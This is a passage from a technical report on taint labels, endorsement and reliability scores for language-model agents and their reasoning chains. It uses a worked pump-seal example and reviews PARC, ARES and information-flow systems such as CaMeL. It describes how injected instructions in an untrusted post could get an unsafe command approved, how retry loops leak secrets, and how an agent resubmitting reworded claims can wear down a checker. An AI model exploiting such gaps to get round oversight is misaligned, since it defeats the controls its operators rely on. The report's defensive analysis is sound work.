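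Noninterference also blocks helpful influence. If the forum post correctly reported that the manufacturer had recalled the seal, a trusted output that relied on that report would violate the formula, just as one that relied on a planted lie would. The two labels do not measure how often a given source's claims are wrong, which is an empirical matter that numerical reliability scores are meant to estimate.

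### Why language models are a hard case

In an ordinary program, an analyst can read off which variables each assignment uses. A language model offers no such list. It computes each new token (a word or part of a word) from the whole context, meaning all the text it has been given and has written so far. Any word in the forum post could affect any later word of the answer. The safe rule therefore gives an output $y$ the join of the labels of every document $c$ in the context $C$:

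$$\ell(y) = \bigsqcup_{c \in C} \ell(c).$$

Once one untrusted document is in the context, everything the model writes afterwards is untrusted.

Searching the output for traces of the untrusted text, instead of using taint labels, can miss leaks because a model can pass on content without repeating it. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026), which deals with leaks of private records, lists paraphrases, selective deletions and coded references as examples. Its checker therefore receives both the outgoing message and every record that could have contributed to it under the taint rules.

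Implicit flow is even harder to spot. If the forum post says that laboratory reports from this site are unreliable, the assistant may ignore report D, and its answer will contain nothing from the post. In a conventional program, a compiler can examine both branches of a condition and restore the earlier label once they rejoin, but a model's choice of what to do next has no written branches to examine.

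Full noninterference is correspondingly restrictive. For secrecy, Costa and colleagues judge that it would effectively forbid an agent to write anywhere public after reading anything secret. They settle for a weaker guarantee, explicit secrecy, which covers direct flows of data but not what an observer could infer from the agent's choice of tools.

Labels also never improve along a chain. If S2 is untrusted, so is K, and so is any note about K that the assistant saves and later rereads. If one document in fifty is untrusted and an assistant reads a hundred documents picked at random, the chance that its context is still untainted is $0.98^{100}$, or about 13%. When nearly every output carries the same label, the label no longer helps anyone decide what to check.

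Dividing work among several agents only partly limits the spread of restrictive labels. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated groups of agents without a language model and counted the tool calls that introduced a restrictive label or ran under one. Each agent kept the most restrictive label it had encountered. With five agents and a task in which 4 of 20 tool calls introduced the label, the share of calls affected was about five percentage points higher when all communication went through a central hub than when agents could communicate directly wherever the task required it. Using more agents reduced the spread, but no arrangement stopped it entirely. If all the agents are linked directly, adding more also quickly increases the number of links that need monitoring.

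Separate conversations make the labels more precise. If the assistant works out S1 in a conversation that contains only the data sheet and the log, the forum post cannot affect the wording of S1, and the safe rule correctly leaves S1 untainted. This works only if the choice of documents for that conversation depends on trusted inputs alone. Otherwise the post could influence S1 through that choice.

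### Three verdicts on the pump

Suppose A, B and D are trusted and C, the forum post, is not. The assistant reads all four sources into one conversation. It then records that it derived S1 from A and B (step 1), S2 from C (step 3), and K from S1 and S2 (step 5). The propagation rule determines whether K counts as tainted.

| Rule | S1 | S2 | K | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By context | tainted | tainted | tainted | Could the post have influenced this output? |
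| By recorded derivation path | untainted | tainted | tainted | Did the recorded reasoning use the post? |
| By support label | stands | stands | stands | Can the claim be derived without the post? |

The context rule taints all three claims because the post was in the assistant's context when it wrote them. If the assistant had written S1 before opening the post, S1 would be untainted.

The path rule follows only the recorded steps. S2 takes its taint directly from C, and K inherits chain taint through S2. If the assistant had based S2 on the laboratory report (step 4) instead, all three claims would be untainted under this rule, even if the post were in the same conversation.

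The support rule takes every recorded alternative into account. With 0 for a trusted assumption and 1 for an untrusted one, a claim $n$ with support label $L(n)$ gets the value

$$\tau(n) = \min_{E \in L(n)} \; \max_{a \in E} \; \tau(a).$$

The maximum is the join within one support set, so one untrusted member taints the whole set. The minimum across sets is the taint of the least tainted one. For K, the set {A, B, C} gives 1 and {B, D} gives 0, so $\tau(K) = 0$ and K is untainted. If the log were untrusted instead of the post, both sets would give 1 and K would be tainted. K would also be tainted if the post were untrusted and {B, D} were a nogood.

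If the assumptions on a recorded path are consistent, they contain at least one minimal support set, so a claim tainted by support label is also tainted by path. If the record is accurate, the context contains everything on the path, so a claim tainted by path is also tainted by context. Neither implication holds in reverse, as S1 and K show.

Anyone deciding whether an agent may act should use the context rule, at least if the source could be hostile. A post that contains instructions to the assistant could influence S1 without appearing among its premises. The path rule would then under-taint S1, and the command to start the pump might be allowed. The same applies if the model's recorded premises are not the ones it used.

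A reviewer who learns that the post was mistaken but not malicious usually needs the path rule. If the record is faithful, that rule identifies S2 and K as the claims whose reasoning needs rechecking, whereas under the context rule the reviewer would have to recheck everything in the conversation.

The support rule is for deciding what to give up. If the engineer withdraws the post, K can stay. But the rule doesn't clear the sentence the assistant wrote. That sentence came from a conversation containing the post, and it may include details that {B, D} doesn't support, such as a caveat or an extra temperature limit.

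Siddiqui and colleagues show how to turn the support verdict into an output that is safe to use. In one of their test questions, somebody asks for two personal details about each of two people. One document contains both details about the first person. The second person's details appear together in another document and also separately in two more. The answer therefore has two minimal sets of documents, one of two and one of three, much like a support label. However, their method finds these sets by testing whether a smaller context still makes the answer likely, rather than by following recorded steps.

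After choosing a set of acceptable labels, their system runs the model again on only the documents with those labels and returns the new answer. For the pump question, it would rerun the model with A, B and D but not C. A mistake in judging which documents mattered could make the new answer worse, but could not let the post's content into it. With only two labels, the post can still affect whether the system returns a trusted answer, because that test uses the original answer, but it cannot affect the trusted answer's content.

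### Endorsement

Because propagation can only lower trust labels, any system that needs to use outside information must have a way to raise them. Endorsement is a deliberate decision to raise a label after a check. It is an exception to noninterference, since it lets untrusted data influence a trusted output. The meaning of the trusted label then depends on who may endorse data and what they check.

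The person or program that endorses data must not be influenced by it. A model that has just read the forum post is a poor judge of it, because the post may contain arguments for its own reliability. In *SafeFlow* (2026), a system for groups of agents, a taint persists until the data meets an explicit release rule. A model's explanation may point to evidence, but it cannot clear the taint. The decision to run the check must also be untainted. If the post can determine which of its claims the engineer examines, its author can steer the engineer towards the true ones.

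Different checks also justify different conclusions:

| Check | What passing it shows | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm who wrote the post | The author is a seal engineer | Whether the author is right |
| Allow only "yes" or "no" through | The post cannot pass on instructions | Whether "yes" is the right answer |
| Compare the post with the laboratory report | The two agree | Whether both repeat the same mistake |
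| Test a type X seal at 60 °C | That seal withstood the test | Whether the seal in the pump is the same |

Costa and colleagues build the yes-or-no check into their labels. They record each value's type alongside its trust label, so a policy can accept a yes-or-no answer drawn from untrusted text while rejecting free text from the same source. They reason that a single bit leaves little room for an attack. This is sensible protection against smuggled instructions, but it doesn't prevent wrong answers. K is itself a yes-or-no answer, and if the pump cannot run at 60 °C, a wrong "yes" does as much damage as the same false claim in free text.

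Small exceptions also add up, since twenty endorsed yes-or-no answers can distinguish over a million possibilities ($2^{20}$), enough to give an attacker considerable influence. Garby and colleagues describe a similar problem with secrecy in CaMeL. Whether the security policy blocked a run could depend on a secret, so observing the outcome could reveal one bit. Because the interpreter ran inside an untracked retry loop, an attacker could repeat the process until they had recovered the whole secret.

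Repeating a check also weakens it. Suppose a checker wrongly passes 5% of false claims, and an agent rewords a rejected claim and resubmits it until it passes. If the errors are independent, a false claim has a $1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%$ chance of passing within twenty attempts. The label "trusted" would then partly reflect how many times the agent tried. Limiting the number of attempts, or recording the rejections alongside the eventual pass, would avoid this.

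Automatic endorsement can even make the label meaningless. If a system endorses every output in the right format, "trusted" comes to mean only "in the right format". Endorsed claims can also help to endorse others. Once the post's claim about type X counts as trusted, a checker may use it as a reference when judging the post's next claim, which means checking the post against itself.

Garby and colleagues require an explicit instruction in the program to endorse a value, meaning to raise its trust label. A reviewer can therefore find every place where endorsement happens. When relaxations are built into the tracking rules instead, they argue, nobody can tell from a given run whether a value passed as intended or leaked. Endorsement in their language also leaves the secrecy guarantee intact, so an engineer can vouch for a confidential document without making it public.

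Testing a seal gives the engineer grounds to endorse S2 but not the whole forum post, which may make other claims about torque or lubricant. Recording the test result as a new assumption, V, is more informative than changing the post's label to trusted, which would leave no test in the record to withdraw. With V added, S2 gains the support set {V}, and K's label becomes {A, B, C}, {B, D}, {A, B, V}. If the oven's thermometer later proves faulty, the engineer withdraws V, and the graph shows what else must be withdrawn.

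## Reliability scores along a chain and the bounds they obey

A trust label with only two values can't distinguish a slightly doubtful source from a worthless one. Several proposals therefore replace the label with a number between 0 and 1 and pass it along the assumption graph. They combine the numbers in different ways, and the choice of method matters even in a graph as small as the one in the pump example.

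In this example, the data sheet (A) has a score of 0.9, the maintenance log (B) 0.95, the forum post (C) 0.6 and the laboratory report (D) 0.8. Each score is the probability that the source is dependable on the point in question. A dependable source's statement is true, but an undependable source's statement may also be true by luck. C and D state the same temperature tolerance, so they could not have different scores if undependable sources were always wrong. We also assume that every step is valid and that the sources fail independently.

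K has two support sets, {A, B, C} and {B, D}. The weakest-link rule gives each set the lowest score among its members and gives K the score of its best set, which makes it a graded version of the support rule for taint. The product rule multiplies the scores within each set and again takes the best set. A further option is to calculate the probability that at least one route holds, meaning that every source in at least one support set is dependable. The log belongs to both sets, so it must be dependable. The laboratory report must be too or, failing that, both the data sheet and the forum post:

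$$0.95 \times (0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.9 \times 0.6) = 0.8626.$$

| Rule | {A, B, C} | {B, D} | K | Assumption about the sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | Whenever the weakest source in a set is dependable, so are the others |
| Product | 0.513 | 0.76 | 0.76 | The sources within a set fail independently |
| At least one route | – | – | 0.863 | All four sources fail independently |

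A picture from Edgington's *The Logic of Uncertainty* (1995) explains the first two rows. Edgington puts two broken matches lengthwise into a matchbox of length 1 and asks how far they must overlap. Let one match have length 0.95, the reliability of the log, and the other 0.8, the reliability of the laboratory report. The overlap is the probability that both are dependable. It is 0.8 if the shorter match lies entirely alongside the longer one, and 0.75 if the matches sit at opposite ends of the box. If the log and the report are independent, it is 0.76. The weakest-link rule gives the pair 0.8, the highest probability it can have, so the rule is less cautious than it sounds.

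### One derivation, several rules

A program does not need a separate record for each rule. In *Provenance Semirings*, Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen (2007) attach a tag to every row of a database and combine the tags with two operations, multiplication for rows used jointly and addition for alternative ways to reach the same result. The tags must form a commutative semiring, which means that the two operations obey the familiar laws of arithmetic but need not allow subtraction or division. One of these laws, $a(b + c) = ab + ac$, ensures that the result is the same whether a program adds alternatives before or after multiplying.

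In the pump example, S1 has the tag $AB + BD$ and S2 has the tag $C + D$. K needs both:

$$K = (AB + BD)(C + D) = ABC + ABD + BCD + BD^2.$$

The four terms match the four unions that de Kleer's procedure used to build K's label. The exponent in $BD^2$ shows that this derivation uses the laboratory report twice, once for the seal's type and once for its tolerance. A program can compute the expression once and evaluate it later by choosing values for the letters and meanings for the two operations.

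| Question | Addition becomes | Multiplication becomes | Value of K |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many derivations are there? | ordinary addition | ordinary multiplication | 4 |
| Does K survive without the forum post? | or | and | yes |
| What is the best weakest-link score? | maximum | minimum | 0.8 |
| What is the best product score? | maximum | ordinary multiplication | 0.684 |

*The Semiring Framework for Database Provenance* (Tannen, 2017) does the same for a conclusion, drawn from two zoologists' notes, about the colour of what cats eat. The same expression gives a confidence of 0.72, a security class of "confidential" or a price of $16, depending on the operations used to evaluate it.

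The product score of 0.684 differs from the 0.76 in the earlier table because multiplying along the graph counts D, the laboratory report, twice in $BD^2$. This lowers that term to 0.608, so the best term becomes $ABD$ at 0.684, which includes a data sheet that K doesn't need. To get 0.76, the program must first reduce the expression to the support label, in which each source appears at most once per set, and then multiply. The minimum rule doesn't have this problem, because the minimum of 0.8 and 0.8 is still 0.8.

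Shared premises make it harder to calculate the probability that at least one route holds. If a program treats K's two support sets as independent, it gets $1 - (1 - 0.513)(1 - 0.76) = 0.883$, which is too high because both sets fail together when the log is wrong. Working upwards claim by claim can instead give a result that is too low. The correct probabilities for S1 and S2 are 0.931 and 0.92, but multiplying them gives an underestimate, 0.857, because the laboratory report supports both claims.

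No choice of two operations on the numbers fixes this, because the probabilities of p and q do not determine the probability of "p and q", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) explains. Green and colleagues describe an older solution that fits their scheme. The tags are events, such as "B is dependable", which the program combines with "and" and "or". It converts the result to a probability only at the end. *Semiring Provenance for Lightweight Description Logics* (2023) also recommends building a true-or-false expression first and then converting it. The conversion can be slow, since no known algorithm is fast on every such expression.

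*ProvSQL* (2025), a system that tracks the provenance and probability of data, includes an example of this overlap. A query returns Paris if the data contain at least two of three people, Dave, Magdalen and Nancy. If each person's row is present with probability 0.5, independently of the others, Paris appears with probability 0.5. Treating the three pairs as independent, even though any two of them share a person, would give 0.578.

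### Guarantees without independence

Often nobody knows whether the sources fail independently. A result in probability logic, which the philosopher Ernest Adams developed, gives a guarantee that holds regardless. Call $U(p) = 1 - P(p)$ the uncertainty of a claim. If a conclusion $\varphi$ follows validly from premises $\gamma_1, \dots, \gamma_n$, then

$$U(\varphi) \le U(\gamma_1) + \dots + U(\gamma_n).$$

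A validly derived conclusion can be false only if at least one premise is false, and the probability of that is at most the sum of the premises' separate probabilities of being false. For {B, D} the sum is 0.05 + 0.2 = 0.25, so K has a probability of at least 0.75, which is the probability that B and D are both true when they overlap as little as possible.

The gap between this guarantee and the weakest-link score grows with the number of premises. If each premise has a probability of 0.95, the results are:

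| Premises | Minimum | Product | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.903 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.599 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.358 | 0 |

The worst case in the last column can occur. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, if the premises are consistent and the argument needs all of them, some assignment of probabilities makes the conclusion's uncertainty equal to the sum of the premises' uncertainties. Adams and Levine (1975), in *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences*, conclude that long arguments need redundancy, so that the conclusion does not depend on every premise.

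Their example is a telephone survey of 1,000 people, 629 of whom say they are Democrats. Suppose each report has a 99% chance of being right. "Exactly 629 are Democrats" depends on all 1,000 reports, whose uncertainties of 0.01 each add up to 10, so the bound guarantees nothing. "At least 600 are Democrats" can be false only if at least 30 of the 629 reports are wrong. On average 6.29 of them will be wrong, so the chance of 30 or more is at most 6.29/30, or about 21%. The weaker conclusion therefore has a probability of at least 79%, even if the errors are related.

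Adams also proved a version of the bound that gives less weight to premises the argument only partly depends on. The weights are based on the minimal sets of premises whose removal leaves the conclusion underivable, which for K are {B}, {A, D} and {C, D}. A premise's weight is 1 divided by the size of the smallest such set that contains it, so B has weight 1 and A, C and D each have weight 1/2. The bound on K's uncertainty is $0.05 + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.1 + 0.4 + 0.2) = 0.4$. This guarantees K a reliability of only 0.6, less than the 0.75 guaranteed by using B and D alone.

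Adams and Levine find the exact worst case by linear programming, a method for maximising a sum under constraints. For K it is again 0.75, so the route through the data sheet and the forum post does not raise the guaranteed minimum. The laboratory report fails 20% of the time and the forum post 40% of the time, and the scores allow the post to fail every time the report does. The rise from 0.76 to 0.863 in the first table therefore comes entirely from assuming independence. Adams and Levine call such an assumption inductive because it needs evidence about the world and does not follow from the logic of the argument.

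### Can a conclusion be more reliable than its premises?

Gilda and Gilda (2026), in *Structured Abductive-Deductive-Inductive Reasoning for LLMs via Algebraic Invariants*, make the weakest-link rule the centre of a system that keeps a scored graph of claims alongside a language model. They claim that no conclusion can be more reliable than its least reliable premise. Their score for a claim is

$$R = \min\bigl(\min_i R(e_i),\ \min_j \max(0,\, R(d_j) - c_j),\ C_L,\ C_F\bigr).$$

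Here $R(e_i)$ is the score of a piece of evidence, adjusted for its age and method of verification, and $R(d_j)$ is the score of an earlier claim. The penalty $c_j$ applies when that earlier claim comes from a different context. $C_L$ is a ceiling based on how far the claim has been tested: 0.35 for a conjecture, 0.75 for a claim consistent with established knowledge, and 1 for one with empirical support. $C_F$ is a ceiling based on how formally the claim is stated and supported, from 0.7 for anecdote to 0.99 for formal proof.

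Suppose S1 and S2 both score 0.8, but the laboratory tested its seal under conditions only similar to those at the site, so a 0.1 penalty reduces its result to 0.7. K is consistent with established knowledge but untested, which limits its score to 0.75. The argument for K is structured but informal, which sets a formality ceiling of 0.85. K's score is the minimum of 0.8, 0.7, 0.75 and 0.85, which is 0.7.

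As a statement about one derivation, the claim is right. The probability that all the premises are true cannot exceed the probability of the least probable one. But the conclusion can also be true when a premise is false:

$$P(K) = P(\text{all premises true}) + P(K \text{ true, some premise false}).$$

If B and D are both dependable with probability 0.76, and half of all such pumps may run at 60 °C anyway, K's probability is $0.76 + 0.24 \times 0.5 = 0.88$, above either rule's score for {B, D}. Edgington makes the same point about arguments with one premise, whose conclusion can never be less probable than the premise. For instance, if the forum post gives a tolerance of 80 °C, "type X tolerates 60 °C" follows from it and is more likely to be true.

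Another drawback is that the formula treats every piece of evidence as necessary. If S2 rests on the laboratory report at 0.8, adding the forum post at 0.6 lowers S2 to 0.6, even though the two sources agree. An extended version of the system lets some kinds of evidence reinforce each other. For example, it combines quality reviews with the formula $a + b - ab$, so reviews at 0.6 and 0.8 give 0.92. This is higher than both inputs, although Gilda and Gilda state that the extension preserves the weakest-link bound.

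Gilda and Gilda base part of their case for the weakest-link rule on possibilistic logic, a theory of uncertainty by Didier Dubois and Henri Prade. It attaches a degree of necessity to each formula, and an inference chain is as strong as its least certain formula. Unlike a probability, the necessity of "p and q" is by definition the smaller of the two separate necessities, so ten premises at 0.95 are as strong together as one. In standard possibilistic logic, the degree attached to a derived formula is a lower bound, which a better derivation can raise. The logic therefore supports the weakest-link rule as a minimum for the conclusion, whereas Gilda and Gilda use it as a maximum.

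They also derive the rule from five conditions: a single premise keeps its score, the order of premises makes no difference, changing a premise affects only the conclusions that depend on it, the result never exceeds the lowest score, and raising a premise's score never lowers the result. Ordinary multiplication also meets all five, contrary to their claim that the minimum is the only one of the usual continuous "and" operations that does. Excluding multiplication requires a stronger condition, that two premises with the same score $x$ together score $x$, which amounts to assuming that the second premise adds no risk of error.

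A minimum can also hide a contradiction. Gilda and Gilda suggest that a low score will reveal one, and in their example the contradictory premises score 0.9 and 0.3. But if the log and the laboratory report contradict each other, {B, D} still scores 0.8. Probabilities would expose the problem, since the probabilities of two incompatible claims cannot add up to more than 1.

The least convincing number in the framework is the ceiling of 0.39 on the reliability score of evidence from current language models. Gilda and Gilda take it from a 2025 Anthropic report, which they cite as finding written reasoning faithful in 25% of cases for one model and 39% for another. But an unfaithful record can still be correct. For example, a model can reach an answer by a shortcut and then write a valid proof of it. The proof misreports how the model got there, but anyone can check it, so it deserves a score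 far above 0.39 and higher than that of a faithful account of bad reasoning.

Gilda and Gilda ran 100 property tests and 16 fuzz tests on their code, with more than 100,000 generated cases each. The tests check that the software follows its rules, but not whether claims with a score of 0.8 turn out to be right 80% of the time. Gilda and Gilda describe the ceilings as default settings that they have not calibrated against outcomes.

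### Scoring a scientific paper's argument

Kunzler Maldaner, Valle and colleagues (2026), in *Plato's Cave*, did compare their scores with outside judgements. Their system has a language model turn a research paper into a graph of up to 16 short statements, each with a role such as hypothesis, evidence, method or conclusion. Other models then search the web and rate each statement on six measures, including credibility and strength of evidence. The ratings yield a quality score $q_v$ for each statement $v$, and the system combines it with the trust in the statements above it, called parents. By default,

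$$t_v = q_v \cdot \min_u \,(t_u \, C_{u \to v}),$$

where $t_u$ is the trust in parent $u$ and $C_{u \to v}$ is the plausibility of the link. The rule takes the minimum across parents but multiplies along the chain. If every quality and every link scores 0.9, trust falls from 0.9 to 0.73 after one link and 0.59 after two.

The direction of the arrows limits what these values mean. The hypothesis is always the root, so trust flows from it towards the evidence. In the example that Kunzler Maldaner and colleagues give the model, the hypothesis that neural networks can improve image classification is a parent of the result that a network reached 95% accuracy. If that result proved fraudulent, the hypothesis would keep the same trust value. In an assumption graph, the arrow would run from the result to the hypothesis.

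Propagated trust also has little influence on the paper's overall score. At the default setting, a parent with no trust lowers a link's confidence by only about 8%. The main measure of an argument's strength is the geometric mean of the link confidences along the best path, so ten links at 0.95 score the same as one.

To validate the scores, Kunzler Maldaner and colleagues used 104 papers in economics, computing and psychology, which they had labelled good, neutral or bad when collecting them. They searched for the settings that best separated good papers from bad. With their preferred settings, a randomly chosen good paper outranked a randomly chosen bad one about 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The rank correlation between the scores and the labels was 0.395.

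These figures come from the same 104 papers used in the search, so performance on new papers is likely to be lower, and Kunzler Maldaner and colleagues report signs of overfitting. They don't compare the system with an outside baseline, such as a language model's direct rating of each paper. The labels apply to whole papers, so the trust values of individual statements remain untested. The researchers therefore present the system as an aid to reviewers, not a definitive measure of quality.

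### Sources that share an origin

Any calculation that raises a claim's score when sources agree depends on knowing which sources are independent. If three independent documents, each with a reliability of 0.8, support a claim, its probability is at least $1 - 0.2^3 = 0.992$. If two of them are copies of the third, the claim has only one source and the figure is 0.8.

Suppose the forum post and the laboratory report both took the temperature tolerance from the same catalogue, F, although the laboratory identified the seal's type itself. The tolerance then depends on F alone, and K's label becomes {A, B, F}, {B, D, F}. With F at 0.8, the probability that at least one route holds is $0.95 \times 0.8 \times 0.98 = 0.745$, down from 0.863. The catalogue is now in every support set, so a reviewer should check it as well as the log. The graph shows this shared source only if somebody records the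 copying. Otherwise C and D remain separate assumptions and the program still calculates 0.863.

Sources can share errors without copying each other. Two laboratories may use the same faulty reference thermometer, and two answers from one language model may repeat the same mistake from its training. For this reason, Gilda and Gilda criticise majority voting over a model's reasoning chains, which wrongly treats agreement among invented chains as evidence.

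Scoring each route by its minimum or product and keeping the highest score avoids counting copies twice. If every route scores 0.8, the result is 0.8 however many documents repeat the claim. But this method also gives no credit for real corroboration. To distinguish corroboration from copying, an investigator has to find out where each document got its information. A shared misprint is much stronger evidence of copying than agreement on a correct figure, since accurate independent sources would also agree on the correct figure.

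## Tests of recovering premises from written reasoning and finding errors with them

Support labels, taint rules and reliability scores all work best with a record of which premises each step depends on. A language model's written reasoning rarely includes one, so another program, usually a second language model, has to recover the premises from the text. Since 2025, researchers have tested how well models do this and whether the recovered premises help find errors.

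### Recovering premises from worked solutions

Mukherjee and colleagues call a solution with premise links a Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chain, or PARC. They tested two ways of extracting the premises. In the aggregative method, a model reads the problem, the solution so far and the next step, and lists all of that step's premises at once. In the dyadic method, the model considers one earlier step at a time and answers yes or no to whether it is a premise. A twenty-step solution takes at most 20 queries with the aggregative method and 190 with the dyadic one.

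The dyadic method also works poorly for joint premises. In the pump example, S1 follows from the data sheet and the maintenance log together. A model given only S1 and the data sheet has to guess that the sheet would be enough if something else were added.

The test problems came from four collections, including GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH (competition problems). A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, wrote the solutions, and Mukherjee and colleagues sampled 50 with the right final answer and 50 with a wrong one. GPT-4o also inserted errors into correct solutions and adjusted the later steps to match. OpenAI's late-2024 reasoning model, o1-preview, produced the reference labels for premises and errors. Two of the researchers checked 71 samples and found problems with the premise labels in four and the error labels in five.

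The table gives results for the aggregative method. Recall is the share of reference premises that the model found, and precision is the share of premises the model listed that are in the reference.

| Model | GSM8K recall | GSM8K precision | MATH recall | MATH precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94% | 86% | 90% | 69% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 98% | 81% | 97% | 70% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89% | 66% | 82% | 51% |
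| Qwen 2.5 7B | 64% | 67% | 60% | 56% |

With the dyadic method, GPT-4o's precision on correct GSM8K solutions fell from 89% to 75%, but its recall rose from 94% to 99%. On solutions with inserted errors, recall fell too, from 95% to 79%. The models often listed indirect premises, such as a premise of a premise.

Mukherjee and colleagues consider recall more important than precision, because a missing premise can make a step impossible to verify while an extra one does no harm. That is reasonable for checking a single step, but less so for working out what a bad input affects. If the graph wrongly lists the forum post as a premise of S1, withdrawing the post appears to remove S1 as well.

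PARC also keeps only one set of premises for each step, so it loses the alternatives that de Kleer's labels record. If the assistant wrote S2 after reading the forum post, an error in the post would count against S2 and K despite the laboratory report.

### Missed and false links in a long chain

Even with a recall of 90%, a model will often fail to trace an error to a distant conclusion, because doing so requires every link in between. If the model misses each link independently with probability 0.1, it records every link in a five-link path with probability $0.9^5 \approx 59\%$, and every link in a ten-link path with probability 35%. When a link is missing, an error at the start of the path is not traced to the conclusion, so the conclusion is under-tainted.

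If an error can reach the conclusion by two separate five-link paths, the chance that at least one is complete rises to $1 - 0.41^2 \approx 83\%$. If the other path has a gap, the claims beyond it may still go unmarked. In practice, misses are unlikely to be independent, since a model that struggles with one kind of step will probably miss the same kind of link again. Some solutions would then keep all their links and others would lose several.

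False links cause the opposite error, spreading taint too far. At GPT-4o's 69% precision on MATH, and again assuming independence, only about 16% of recorded five-link paths would contain no false links. This overstates the harm, because some links counted as false lead to indirect premises, on which the step still depends. Such a link can even reconnect a path broken by a missed link.

The PARC results score individual links, so they don't show how often the graph would identify the right dependent claims after a premise is withdrawn. The share of correct links is an imperfect guide to this. A graph with many redundant links could still identify every dependent claim, and one missing link near the source could hide a dozen of them.

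### Finding errors with the recovered premises

The full PARC procedure has three stages:

1. The model extracts the premises of every step.
2. It looks for a mathematical error in each step on its own, then checks whether the step is logically consistent with its premises, without seeing the rest of the solution.
3. A program follows the links and marks an accumulation error wherever a step passed both checks but has an incorrect premise.

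For comparison, Mukherjee and colleagues also had the models classify each step given the whole preceding solution. With premises instead of the full context, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 69% to 80% on GSM8K and from 67% to 76% on MATH. They summarize the gain as 6 to 16 percentage points, but the results for all seven models on four collections range from a loss of 5 points for Llama 3.1 8B on MATH to a gain of 17 for Qwen 2.5 72B on GSM8K.

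The breakdown by type of step, for GSM8K solutions with wrong answers, explains where the gain comes from.

| Type of step | GPT-4o, full context | GPT-4o, premises | Llama 3.1 70B, full context | Llama 3.1 70B, premises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 96% | 94% | 97% | 89% |
| Native error | 48% | 55% | 61% | 75% |
| Accumulation error | 13% | 45% | 12% | 58% |

Detection of accumulation errors improves most because the third stage replaces the model's judgement with a rule. Models tend to call a valid step correct even when it builds on a wrong one. The rule automatically marks such a step as an accumulation error, but only if the model found the original mistake, and GPT-4o still missed almost half of the original mistakes.

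The same rule spreads false alarms, because when one correct step is wrongly marked as an error, every step that depends on it is marked as an error too. When GPT-4o checked MATH solutions that had reached the right answer, its accuracy fell from 99% with the full context to 92% with premises. For Llama 3.1 8B, it fell from 91% to 51%.

Better premise extraction would have made little difference on these problems, and judging the steps was the harder part. GPT-4o scored 79% on GSM8K with the reference premises and 80% with its own. On MetaMathQA, it scored 83% with the reference premises and 79% with its own. GPT-4o also did much better on errors that a model had inserted (87% on GSM8K) than on solutions that had gone wrong naturally (65%), so benchmarks with artificial errors probably overstate how well these methods work.

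### Judging claims on a sample of earlier ones

PARC treats each step as either right or wrong, so a slightly doubtful step either invalidates everything after it or has no effect. *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (You, Xue and colleagues, 2025) uses probabilities instead. Its method, ARES, judges each claim using only the earlier claims that it has sampled as sound.

The chain starts with $n$ base claims, $C_1, \dots, C_n$, which are the report's assumptions under another name. The next $m$ claims are derived. A language model serves as the entailment model $\mathcal{E}(P, H)$, which returns a number between 0 and 1 for how strongly the premises $P$ entail the claim $H$. One run works as follows:

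1. Include each base claim $C_i$ with probability $p_i$, its given reliability.
2. Ask the entailment model how strongly the included claims entail the next derived claim.
3. Include that claim with a probability equal to the answer, then move on to the next.

A claim's score is its average entailment over many runs. This estimates

$$\tau_k = \sum_{\alpha} \mathcal{E}\bigl(C(\alpha), C_{n+k}\bigr) \Pr[\alpha],$$

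where $\alpha$ is one selection of the $n + k - 1$ earlier claims, $C(\alpha)$ is the list of claims in it, and $\Pr[\alpha]$ is the probability that a run produces it. The number of selections doubles with every claim, which is why the method samples them.

In the pump example, suppose the four sources have their earlier scores of 0.9, 0.95, 0.6 and 0.8, and the entailment model returns 1 when the included claims are enough to support the claim being checked and 0 otherwise. K then scores 0.863, the probability that at least one route to it holds. Each run draws the laboratory report once and uses the result for both S1 and S2, so ARES doesn't wrongly treat the two claims as independent. It also needs no recorded links, since any included claim can serve as a premise. But it gives only a score, so finding out what depends on the forum post would require setting the post's probability to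 zero and running the procedure again.

The number of runs $N$ needed for an error of at most $\varepsilon$ in every score, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, is

$$N \ge \frac{\ln(2m/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

For ten derived claims, an error of 0.1 and 95% confidence, this gives $\ln(400)/0.02$, or about 300 runs. The paper's figure of 265 corresponds to 90% confidence. A chain of fifty derived claims needs only about 380 runs, but halving the permitted error quadruples the number. The program reuses repeated queries, so it needed only 3% to 31% of the theoretical number of samples.

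ARES did best on ClaimTrees, a synthetic dataset of chains built from made-up rules such as "H3 gives AZ". The researchers remove one rule, so one step relies on a rule that does not exist. In one example, the chain derives SG from a missing rule and then correctly applies a real rule to SG. A checker given all the earlier claims accepts the second step, but ARES rejects it because SG never enters the sample. With GPT-4o-mini as the entailment model, ARES had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall, averaged here over sound and unsound claims) of 90.3%, compared with 62.8% for the best alternative. On chains of up to 50 steps, ARES stayed at 89% or above, while the other methods fell to between 30% and 40%.

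ARES gave weaker results on more natural reasoning. On PRMBench, which contains original solutions and altered versions of them, a plain model judge that read the whole chain scored 64.3% with GPT-4o-mini and ARES scored 64.0%, a difference well within the variation between test runs. With Qwen3-4B, the judge scored 67.5% and ARES 63.6%. The paper's text nevertheless describes ARES as the best method on PRMBench with GPT-4o-mini. Across four datasets and two models, ARES had the highest average F1 in four of the eight comparisons. According to You and colleagues, natural datasets contain fewer propagated errors, and their annotators don't always mark them, so ARES's main strength has less effect there.

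The paper claims "certified statistical guarantees" of soundness for each step, but the guarantee covers only the difference between the estimated score and $\tau_k$, which both depend on the same entailment model. If that model gives 1 to an invalid inference, more samples only make the wrong score more precise. This is a practical problem, since Qwen3-4B often accepted whatever claim came next.

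ARES also takes the base claims' probabilities as inputs and doesn't check them. Setting them all to 1 worked best on ClaimTrees, as expected, since the rules there are true by stipulation. This result is little evidence of how ARES would handle claims from an unreliable source, such as an anonymous forum post.

### Translating the steps into logic

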